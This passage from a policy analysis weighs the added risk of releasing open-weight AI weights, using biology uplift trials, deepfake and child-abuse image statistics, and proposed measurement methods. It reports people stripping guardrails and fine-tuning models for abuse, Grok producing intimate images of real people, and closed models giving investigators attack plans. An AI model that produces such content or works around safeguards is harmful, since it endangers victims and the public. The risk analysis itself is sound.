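Other measurements suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, more of the AI group than the internet group completed the step. They combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.6. They chose this analysis after the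 trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

The participants' habits help to explain why good test scores did not lead to success in the lab. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because a video shows what a technique looks like. The models often gave wrong answers in the DNA assembly task, and a beginner may miss a mistake that an expert would catch. People who used AI more did not do better in the cell-growing task. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to see the models as less helpful, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

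### What open-weight models know now

Both 2025 trials used closed models. Open-weight models have since scored higher than novices did with those closed models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 open-weight models, including the company's own Beam, on tests that overlap with those in the novice study.

| Test | Experts without AI | Novices with AI, 2025 | Best open-weight model alone, 2026 |
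|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 22% | 28% | 56% (GLM-5.2) |
| Laboratory work on human pathogens | 31% | 41% | 61% (Beam) |
| Molecular biology | 33% | 25% | 59% (Kimi K3) |

Reflection AI used text-only questions and more recent versions of some tests, so the last column is only roughly comparable with the others. Still, all 13 models scored at least 48% on the pathogen test. Working alone, the closed models in the study by Zhang and colleagues averaged 41% on it.

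Closed models have improved too. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that designed several of these tests, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with the biological filters off. The model beat every expert score on the knowledge tests. Its results were also strong, but less conclusive, on tasks where it had to act as an agent.

The best open-weight models do not seem far behind the best closed models. The non-profit SaferAI found the open-weight GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks, which have both peaceful and harmful applications.

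CAISI found in July that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. It also left the model's trained refusals in place, so a modified version would answer more readily than these results show.

None of these scores measures uplift. Reflection AI acknowledges that its tests don't show whether a model can complete laboratory work or make a user better at it. Researchers can test a model's hacking ability by letting it attack a simulated network and seeing how far it gets. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) concludes that biology has no single equivalent test, and calls uplift there "more ambiguous, uneven, and stage-specific" than in hacking.

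In deciding whether to publish Beam, Reflection AI rated its biological risk "Limited", meaning in part that the model did not materially increase the threat compared with similar open-weight models. Beam scored highest of the 13 models on the pathogen test, but GLM-5.2 was only 0.3 points behind, so the rating is reasonable as a judgement of marginal risk, though not of total risk. Filtering dangerous biology out of the training data is the safeguard most likely to keep working after release, but Reflection AI says it has left filters aimed at particular harms for the future.

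### What the laboratory trial can't rule out

The Active Site trial is good evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models could turn an ordinary beginner into a capable virologist in two months. The models probably didn't make beginners more than about 2.6 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The filters were switched off, so they can't explain why the AI group did no better.

The result also applies, with some caution, to open-weight models of similar ability. This is an advantage of testing closed models first, as NTIA proposed. But the trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. By then, developers had released better models. The leading open-weight models of December 2026 are much more capable than those tested in the trial.

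It is hard to judge how much that matters. Higher scores on knowledge tests are weak evidence of greater uplift, because the trial found a wide gap between test scores and uplift. If hand skills were the main obstacle, a model with more knowledge of biology may help a beginner no more than the old one did. But some obstacles were the models' mistakes about DNA, which newer models may avoid. Users may also get better at asking for help. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a model has a better chance of explaining a failed experiment when it is given a picture of it.

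Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. They mention tools that automate laboratory work, which could reduce the need for hands-on skill.

### Beginners and people who need only a little help

Sceptics can point out that the trial's participants had easier work than an attacker would. Active Site gave them a working laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and never asked anyone to carry out the whole process. An attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials and complete the whole process without drawing attention. The internet group also did about as well as the AI group, which appears to strengthen Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that the information is already available online.

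Sceptics also stress that an attacker needs materials. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a set of research priorities for AI safety, recommends screening synthetic DNA orders worldwide to give defenders an advantage. It also calls for more uplift studies.

A model's help can matter even when the laboratory work is difficult. Suppose an attacker has to plan the work and then carry it out, and a model raises the chance of a good plan from 20% to 80%. If the chance of carrying it out stays at 1%, the overall chance of success rises from 0.2% to 0.8%, which is still small but four times as high. The need for tacit skill means the model adds almost nothing only if the few people with the necessary hand skills can also plan the work without it. This is plausible for an experienced virologist but less so for someone trained in a neighbouring field.

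People who worry most about release therefore tend to focus less on the average beginner. Gopal and colleagues cite an estimate that as many as 30,000 researchers have the laboratory skills to assemble an influenza virus. Hong and colleagues think trained users can get more from a model because they ask better questions and notice its errors. Their trial excluded trained users, so it can't show how much a model would help them.

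According to *BioTIER* (2026), Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.8 could plausibly help people with basic technical backgrounds to pursue known kinds of biological weapon, but did not think it had reached the company's higher threshold, which concerns help for experts and new kinds of weapon. OpenAI still classes GPT-5.5 as "High" in biology. These judgements are precautionary, but if they are right about these closed models, an open-weight model of equal ability would offer the same help without guardrails.

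A little help matters more when the person was already close to succeeding. Suppose 1,000 beginners each have a one-in-a-million chance of carrying out an attack, and ten trained people each have a one-in-a-hundred chance. If a model makes everyone 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the beginners add 0.0004 expected attacks and the trained people add 0.04, a hundred times as many. Even if the trained people became only 5% more likely to succeed, because they already knew most of what the model could tell them, they would add 0.005, still more than the beginners would.

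These numbers are invented, and the most important is the number of trained people who want to carry out an attack. If there are none, the trials on beginners test the relevant group. If there are even a few, a release could add a serious risk even if a trial on undergraduates found almost no uplift.

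## What sexual deepfakes show about harm already done

People already misuse open-weight image generators, which are models that turn a written description into a picture. Since 2022, people have used these models to make sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake sexual images of real people, without the consent of those shown. Many of the victims are children. This is the harm for which Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk in 2024.

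The evidence strongly suggests that one early release made this abuse much easier. But nobody knows what share of today's images comes from open-weight models, and a closed service has also recently produced such images in enormous numbers.

### Two image generators, one closed and one open

Before 2022, making a convincing fake usually took time and skill with photo-editing software. Two image generators released that year made realistic pictures much easier to produce. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares what happened to the two generators.

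OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April as a closed service. The company filtered sexual images out of the training data, blocked explicit requests and celebrities' names, and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers later got past some of these guardrails, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used the service to make sexual images of particular people on a large scale.

Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion in August 2022. It had trained the model on images from the web, which included pornography and some child abuse material. The licence was unenforceable, and users could easily switch off its safety filter. At first people mostly made fakes of celebrities. Within months, others had altered the model to produce sexual images more readily and written software that let people without technical skill make fakes of anyone whose photographs they had.

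Some of these people built websites and apps, so their customers never had to download a model. Kamachee and colleagues cite an analysis by the research company Graphika, which found that 34 providers of such images had more than 24 million visitors in September 2023.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of publishing the weights, because the two models also had different training data. OpenAI could also see misuse that outsiders could not. Still, people could build these services on Stable Diffusion without asking Stability AI, and the company had no way to shut them down.

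### What the Internet Watch Foundation counts

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds child abuse images online and gets them removed. Its analysts assess the material themselves and count an AI-generated image as realistic if people could not tell it from a photograph, because UK law then treats it as one.

| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
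| Reports containing realistic AI-generated material | 193 | 491 | Not available |
| Realistic AI-generated still images | About 7,000 (implied) | 4,586 | 6,310 |
| Realistic AI-generated videos | 13 | 3,443 | Not included |
| Children's reports of faked sexual images of themselves | Not available | 397 | 420 |

The size of the increase depends on the measure. Reports rose by 154% in 2025, according to IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). But the number of images and videos rose by only 14%, to 8,029, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). That implies about 7,000 items in 2024, nearly all of them still images. If the IWF counted both years the same way, still images fell by about a third in 2025.

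*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF then found 40% more of these images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. These swings are partly noise, since one offender can make a large set of images of the same child. But the rise in videos, from 13 to 3,443 in a year, is too large to dismiss as noise. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) puts 65% of the videos in the most severe legal category.

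AI-generated images were only 1% of the 449,298 abuse images that the IWF recorded in 2025, according to its report *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. The true number of AI-generated images is higher, because analysts can't count images that offenders keep to themselves and may mistake some fakes for photographs. Often analysts recognise a fake only because they already know the victim.

The children's reports come from a service that helps young people get sexual images of themselves taken offline. These reports are closer to a count of victims, but CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* cautions that some of the images may have been made with ordinary photo editing.

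None of these counts identify which model made an image. Casper and colleagues, citing the IWF among others, report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse material. Indirect evidence also suggests that offenders use open-weight models. The IWF finds new images of known victims, and says offenders can fine-tune models on photographs of real abuse. Few offenders would risk doing this on the servers of a company that hosts a closed model. Open-weight models therefore probably account for many of these images, but the evidence doesn't establish what share.

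### Which video models people use

Kamachee and colleagues tried to find out which open-weight video models people use for sexual content. In October 2025 they picked the ten most popular model families and counted search results for each on six Reddit forums, on the leading site for sharing models adapted for sexual content, and on an archive of that site.

Two model families accounted for about 86% of the results on the sexual Reddit forums. On the sharing site, one family accounted for 94% of the sexual videos and 91% of the others, so its share of the sexual videos reflects its popularity on the site and doesn't show that it is especially suited to abuse. The Reddit results are better evidence of a difference between models, because the same family accounted for 40% of the results on the sexual forums but only 16% on the ordinary ones.

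The researchers counted all kinds of sexual content, including videos that harm nobody, and assumed this count was a reasonable guide to abuse. They also compared open-weight models mainly with each other, so the percentages can't show how much abusive video comes from closed models.

None of the ten developers had reported testing whether fine-tuning would make its model produce sexual images. Kamachee and colleagues asked all ten for more information and got one brief reply.

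### Sexualised images made with Grok

In December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, let users of the social network X ask its closed model Grok to edit photographs. People used it to undress women and children in pictures. Grok posted the results publicly in the same conversation, so users didn't need a separate app to make the images or another place to publish them.

A deepfake researcher counted 7,751 sexualised images in one hour on 8 January 2026, according to Kamachee and colleagues. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child abuse images at 23,000 or more, citing research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. That is several times the number of AI-generated images the IWF found in all of 2025, although the two organisations used different methods.

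The Grok figures show that keeping a model's weights closed prevents little of this abuse if the host chooses weak guardrails. They don't show that closed models cause more of it than open-weight models. Researchers could attribute these images to Grok because it posted them under its own name, but nobody can make a similar count for private copies of an open-weight model.

Unlike Stability AI in 2022, xAI could change its model's behaviour for every user. Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January 2026. Within three days X said it had introduced measures to stop Grok from making intimate images of people. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reports a narrower promise from X, that Grok would stop undressing real people in places where this is illegal. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue,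 whichever is greater. The European Commission also opened an investigation. Ofcom was still publishing updates on its case in October.

The abuse continued after X's changes. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) sampled Grok's public replies at random times between 19 February and 27 March. The sample had about 2 million conversations, and roughly 50,000 of them contained a Grok-made image that could be analysed. A language model flagged 2,643 suspicious cases, and a person checked each one. In 1,526 conversations, about 3% of those with analysable images, a user had asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had made it. Excluding the 57 cases in which users seemed to be asking for pictures of themselves lowers the rate to 2.94%.

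Fontana and colleagues had no comparable sample from early January, so they can't show how much X's changes helped. They also couldn't see images that X had already removed or any private conversations.

In their data, nine users were responsible for a fifth of the cases, and 170 repeat users for more than half. X could have done more by banning them, though some would have opened new accounts.

### What has reduced the harm

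Stability AI came close to running an experiment on training data. In November 2022 it released a second version of Stable Diffusion, trained on data from which it had filtered adult content. After users complained, it apparently stopped filtering so strictly for a successor released in July 2023. Kamachee and colleagues counted the altered versions tagged as sexual on the leading sharing site:

| Model | Filtered for adult content? | Altered versions tagged as sexual |
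|---|---|---|
| First version, 2022 | Weakly | 37,075 |
| Second version, 2022 | Yes | 186 |
| Successor, 2023 | Apparently not | 19,015 |

The second version was also worse at depicting celebrities and imitating artists, which may also have put some people off. But the difference is so large that filtering probably explains much of it. As with the text models that O'Brien and colleagues filtered, someone could still have trained the model on what was missing. Few people did, because they could go on using the first version. Filtering kept the second release from adding much harm, but it may have done little to reduce the total.

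Filtering also has to be thorough. The developer of the most popular video model wrote, in a single sentence without details, that it had filtered sexual content out of its training data, but people still widely used the model to make such content.

Hosting sites can make altered models harder to find. In May 2025, under pressure from new laws and payment companies, the leading sharing site banned models designed to imitate real people. The news site 404 Media called the ban a "major blow" to the trade. Users then reposted more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, where some stayed up for nearly five months despite requests to remove them.

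Kamachee and colleagues think such obstacles are still worthwhile, because many of the people who make these images are teenagers with little technical skill. They compare the problem to piracy, citing a study which found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%, even though determined users could still find copies. The argument is reasonable, but they have no similar measurement for deepfakes. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) also recommends stricter rules for payment companies, model hosts and file-sharing services, because the people who trade in these images depend on those services.

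The evidence that criminal law reduces the number of images is weaker. In April 2025 the US Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. Within a week a major deepfake site closed after a company it relied on cut off service. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compares deepfake activity on three other forums with an estimate of what it would have been without the law and the closure, based on activity in each forum's other pornographic sections. The actual activity was as high as the estimate or higher.

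Some of the abuse had probably moved from the closed site to these forums. The study did not account for the abuse that disappeared with that site, so the total may still have fallen. It also covered only the months up to September 2025 and found no sign that the forums were taking images down. It is therefore weaker evidence that enforcing a law would fail than that announcing one doesn't deter people.

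Kamachee and colleagues report that police have made dozens of arrests connected with one international group that produced AI-generated child abuse images. But *Traces of Abuse* (2026) explains that a fake makes it harder to identify the culprit. A real intimate photograph often points to whoever was present, while anyone with ordinary pictures of the victim could have made a fake.

Newer laws also cover the tools. The UK has made it illegal to adapt or distribute models designed to make child abuse images, with up to five years in prison, according to bdnews24's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in the first week of December 2026. In Arkansas, the attorney general can sue the developer of an image generator used to make a deepfake if the developer had no reasonable safeguards. This gives developers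 a reason to filter their training data.

### What carries over to other harms

Sexual deepfakes are an unusually strong case against release because many people want to make them, and harming someone with the image takes no further skill. By contrast, a hacker still has to break in and make money from the attack, and someone trying to make a biological weapon has to succeed in the laboratory. Image generators can also run on a good home computer, unlike the leading open-weight language models.

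The victims can't protect themselves with a software update. British authorities advise parents to keep children's pictures off social media or share them only with private groups, but this doesn't stop a classmate who already has the pictures. Defenders also gain little from the same model. An image generator doesn't help a girl whose classmates have made a fake of her. A platform might use one to train software that detects fakes, though an older or closed generator may be good enough for that.

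The amount of harm from deepfakes is therefore a poor guide to the harm that GLM-5.3 or a model with biological knowledge will do. A better guide is how people used the published weights. They removed the guardrails, shared altered copies and built services for customers who could not do this themselves. People with little skill may be unable to set up a large language model today, but that protects their targets only until somebody sells them access to one that is already running.

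How much harm a release adds also depends on when it happens. When Stability AI published its first model, the closest closed alternative blocked sexual requests, and editing photographs by hand took skill. Releasing a similar image model today adds much less harm because so many are already available. The first good open-weight video models could add more harm again, because image generators are a poor substitute for them.

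## What evidence would decide the question

The evidence on deepfakes is unusually direct because anyone could see the websites that people had built using published model weights. On hacking and biology, the two sides still disagree about four questions of fact, and for each we can say beforehand which findings would favour which side.

| Disputed point | Suggests that release adds harm | Suggests that release adds little |
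|---|---|---|
| Do private copies make attacks possible? | Investigators trace attacks to private copies run by people who had failed with other tools | People with private copies mostly use them for things they could already do |
| Do bans stop attackers? | Most banned users give up or become less effective | Most carry on just as well with another closed service, or without AI |
| Do guardrails reduce uplift? | People succeed clearly more often with an unguarded model than with a guarded one | Both groups succeed about equally often |
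| Who reaches software flaws first? | After a release, more exploits appear before fixes reach users | After a release, more fixes reach users before exploits appear |

### Following attackers

To attribute an attack to a model's release, investigators would need to trace it to a private copy, show that the attack depended on the model's help, and show that the attacker could not have managed without the model. Police who seize the attacker's computer may find the weights and saved conversations. The last of these is harder to show, unless there is a record of earlier attempts, such as refusals from closed services and failed break-ins. Ten well-documented cases would show that release adds some harm, but not that it adds more than it helps defenders prevent.

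Former attackers can describe things that aren't recorded in any log. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) draws on interviews with former members of the Nigerian militant group Boko Haram, who told Juelich they had begun using AI years earlier. Researchers could ask former attackers which models they used, whether a model ever refused to help and what they did next. Their answers wouldn't depend on what AI companies choose to disclose, though memories are unreliable and people who leave a group may differ from those who stay.

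A study of banned users should record what they use next. If they move to another closed service, that service's guardrails have failed and open weights have made no difference. If they move to an open-weight model, earlier releases have made the ban less effective. That would be evidence that those releases added harm, but also that releasing another model of similar ability would add little.

Some banned criminals would have stopped anyway, so the study needs a comparison group. A host can't leave known criminals alone for the sake of research. But if its software gives each account a risk score and bans those above a threshold, accounts just above the threshold should be much like those just below it. If the users just above it go on to commit far fewer attacks than those just below, the ban is probably the reason.

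### Trials with unguarded models

Past trials mostly measured how much AI helps people beyond what they can do with the internet, rather than how much removing its guardrails adds. To measure the effect of removing guardrails, researchers could give one group an open-weight model through a host with strict guardrails, and another group a copy of the same model with its guardrails removed. A third group with only the internet would show whether either version helped. Adding a fourth group with the best closed model would show whether people could get as much help without the open-weight release.

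A trial needs to use a copy of the model with its guardrails removed because, as the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* points out, uplift becomes observable only when guardrails have failed. If the model often refuses, the trial partly measures those refusals.

People using guarded models might still get considerable help. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) describes a test by the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress. According to Juelich, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all gave its investigators viable plans for terrorist attacks, including bombings and strikes on the electrical grid. Carrying out an attack takes much more than a plan, but if closed models provide such plans, an open-weight model without guardrails adds less at the planning stage than people might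 assume.

Such a trial would have to be large. If 5% of one group and 10% of another succeeded, each group would need about 430 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Active Site's laboratory trial, in which about 5% to 7% completed the core tasks, had 153 people altogether.

Even a large trial would answer only part of the question about biological weapons. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models the risk using six quantities, including the number of people with the resources and intent to attack, their technical and operational success rates, the chance of an epidemic, and the number of deaths. A trial can improve the estimates of the success rates but not the estimate of how many people would try, and doubling that number doubles the expected number of attacks.

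### Dating fixes and exploits

For each software flaw, researchers could record when a fix had reached most users and when someone first used the flaw in an attack. If the fix came first for 70% of serious flaws before a model's release and for 50% afterwards, attackers would have gained, even if defenders had fixed more flaws than ever. A count of newly found flaws can't show whether attackers or defenders are gaining, since defenders find many of them.

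Victims often discover an attack months after it happens, so recent flaws will look safer than they are. Researchers should therefore wait the same length of time before classifying flaws from each period. They would also need to know which models people used to find the flaws, since closed models can also change the balance between attackers and defenders.

### Why crime figures are hard to read

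Many victims of cybercrime never report it. A company may pay a ransom quietly to protect its reputation, or never notice that someone copied its data. If the share of victims who report stayed constant, recorded crime would understate actual crime but still show whether it was rising. News about software flaws probably raises that share by making companies look harder for break-ins. If the share rises from 20% to 22%, recorded crime rises by 10% even though actual crime has not changed.

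The reports also rarely identify a model. A phishing email or a piece of malware can look much the same whether a closed model, an open-weight model or a person wrote it. Tse and colleagues explain that a hosting service can attach hidden labels to what a model produces, but someone running a private copy can leave them out or remove them. A missing label is still poor evidence of a private copy, because many hosts may not label text and some criminals don't use AI. Casper and colleagues list how to trace models and their uses among the technical problems researchers still have to solve.

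Developers of closed models hold some of the most useful records and decide which to publish. Companies on both sides have a commercial interest in the dispute, and their choice of which cases to investigate and describe can give a misleading impression even if they falsify nothing. Independent researchers with access to the logs could check for this.

Closed models keep improving, so if attacks rise after a developer publishes a model's weights, attackers may be using that model, a better closed model or both.

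### How long a before-and-after study would take

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that police record 100 serious incidents a month, and that a release raises the true rate by 10%. Suppose also that nothing else changes and that each incident happens independently of the others. A monthly count that averages 100 will typically vary by about √100, or 10. The typical variation in the difference between one month before the release and one month after it is

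√(100 + 110) ≈ 14.5

This is larger than the true difference of 10. About a quarter of the time, the month after the release would show no increase.

With *n* months of data on each side, the expected difference grows to 10*n*, while its typical variation grows only to √(210*n*). Researchers commonly look for a difference at least 1.96 times the typical variation, because chance alone produces one that large only about one time in twenty. The expected difference reaches this level when

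10*n* ≥ 1.96 × √(210*n*)

This gives *n* ≥ 8.1, or about nine months of data on each side. Even then, the study would have only slightly better than an even chance of detecting the effect. For an 80% chance, it would need about 17 months on each side.

Real data would take longer to interpret. If police learn of only one incident in five, the monthly counts fall to 20 and 22, and the time needed rises from nine months to about 41. Incidents also come in clusters. The hacker who breached about 100 companies in autumn 2026 could have doubled a month's count in this example by himself.

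Cybercrime was already rising, too. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, cybercrime losses reported to the FBI grew from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. That is growth of about 2% a month. If incidents grew at the same rate, there would be almost 20% more of them in the nine months after a release than in the nine months before it, even if the release had no effect. Researchers could subtract the trend, but they would have to guess whether it would have continued without the release.

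The study's result would be out of date by the time it finished. *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open-weight ones. If that lag holds, someone will release an open-weight model as good as today's best closed one before the study's nine months are over. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out within about three months of GLM-5.3's, so any later rise in attacks could be due to either model.

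Larger effects show up much sooner. With the same invented numbers, a 50% rise would stand out within a month. A before-and-after study is therefore much better at testing predictions of immediate disaster, such as those Lambert disputed in October, than at detecting a modest rise.

### Better comparisons

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by comparing different targets over the same period. In Epoch AI's experiment, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on Firefox but failed against Chrome. Before a release, testers could list products that the new open-weight model can attack and similar products that it can't. If the release increases harm, attacks should rise mainly on the first group, while a general rise in crime should affect both.

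Suppose each group suffers 50 attacks a month before the release, and afterward the first group suffers 60 while the second still suffers 50. The total increase is the same as before and would again take about nine months to detect, but a general rise in crime could no longer explain the result.

The best closed models would need to be able to attack both groups. Otherwise, an improvement in closed models could produce the same pattern. Attackers might also switch from the second group to the first, which would make the release look more harmful than it was. The list would be useful to criminals, so testers would have to keep it secret, perhaps by leaving it with a government body such as AISI until the study was over.

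Staggered releases offer another way to compare misuse before and after a model's weights are published. Florian Brand says in a podcast with Lambert (2026), *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, that developers increasingly offer a model as a service for a few weeks before publishing its weights. If misuse rises when the service opens, the model's abilities are the likely cause. A further rise when the weights come out would suggest that private copies add to misuse.

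This comes close to measuring marginal risk relative to a closed service, but a two-week gap is too short. At 100 incidents a month, misuse would have to rise by about 45% from one two-week period to the next to stand out from chance. Criminals also need time to set up a new model. A developer could instead wait three months, or randomly assign each of its models a delay of one month or four. Random assignment would keep the developer from distorting the comparison by choosing the longer delay only for its most dangerous models. Several developers would have to take part, because a single developer releases too few leading models for this to work quickly.

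Hosts could also pool what they know about attackers through a neutral organisation. When a host bans a gang, it could share samples of the gang's malware and the addresses of its servers. If the same malware later turned up on a victim's network, the organisation could ask every participating host whether it had seen the gang since the ban. If none had, the gang might have been running a private copy of the model, but it might also have used stolen accounts, a host outside the scheme or no AI at all. The evidence would be much stronger if investigators also got into the gang's servers.

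Hosts of open-weight models would need to take part, or the organisation could not tell a host's customer from someone running the model privately. The scheme would also need strict limits on what hosts share about customers, because some will be innocent people whose accounts a criminal has stolen.

### Predictions made in advance

People can easily interpret any attack afterwards as proof of what they already believed. This is harder if they wrote down a forecast beforehand that was specific enough to be proved wrong.

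The Belfer Center's nine predictions about the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack are an attempt at this. Stephen Casper, who co-wrote them, described them in an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*. He and his colleagues count an attack as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. Casper expects the harm to come through biological, chemical or cyber means, and he expects that the model involved will probably be either a poorly safeguarded closed model or an open-weight one.

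The forecast about the means of attack doesn't bear directly on open weights. The forecast about the model does, but it can't settle the dispute because it covers both open-weight models and poorly safeguarded closed ones. It would be wrong if terrorists used a well-safeguarded closed model, but even that might be hard to establish, because after an attack people will tend to call any closed model that helped the attackers poorly safeguarded. The forecasters could avoid this by setting a standard now, such as a minimum score on a published test of guardrails. They could also give separate probabilities for an open-weight and a closed model.

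In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, CSIS expects AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", as extremists take advantage of AI built into everyday software. This need not contradict Casper, since both a slow increase and one very large attack could happen. If the slow increase is the main effect, it will be especially hard to measure, because small rises take a long time to detect.

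The Forecasting Research Institute has already asked AI experts, the general public and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) to forecast cybercrime losses, AI-caused harm on various scales and when a major government will restrict the release of a model. Forecasts of total harm don't show how much harm a release adds. To estimate that, the institute could ask for two forecasts of cybercrime losses, one if a particular developer publishes its model's weights by a certain date and one if it doesn't. Only the forecast whose condition came true could be scored, but scores over many releases would show which forecasters to trust.

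The forecasts would still be weakest for unprecedented disasters. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that analysts can't assign probabilities to catastrophes they haven't thought of, and that people tend to infer future risks only from past ones. They propose that analysts systematically invent and refine scenarios of large-scale harm. This can reveal dangers that crime figures would miss, but a vivid scenario is not evidence that the danger is likely.

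### Laws that require incident reports

Two American state laws will produce some of the missing records. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

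California's definition of a critical incident includes catastrophic harm, with thresholds like those Casper uses. It also covers injuries from the theft of a model's weights or from loss of control over a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Reports of these incidents should be most informative about closed models, whose developers can examine their logs after an attack.

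Incident reports will provide much less evidence about downloaded models, because a developer can't report misuse it never discovers. The duty to report falls on developers, so a company that only hosts someone else's model generally doesn't have to report. The duty may also be hard to enforce against a developer in China, where the leading open-weight models come from. California also lets members of the public report incidents, but a victim usually knows even less about the attacker's model than the developer does.

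The thresholds also exclude most of the crimes in dispute. Someone who extorts 17 organisations or hacks 100 companies may do far less than $1 billion in damage and kill nobody. A large increase in such crimes could leave the number of reported catastrophes at zero.

A more useful system would collect reports of smaller incidents from victims, hosts and security companies as well as developers. Each report could state whether investigators had identified the model, whether the attacker ran it privately or through a host, and how they knew. The most common answer at first would be "unknown", but recording it would at least keep people from assuming that unidentified models were all closed or all open.
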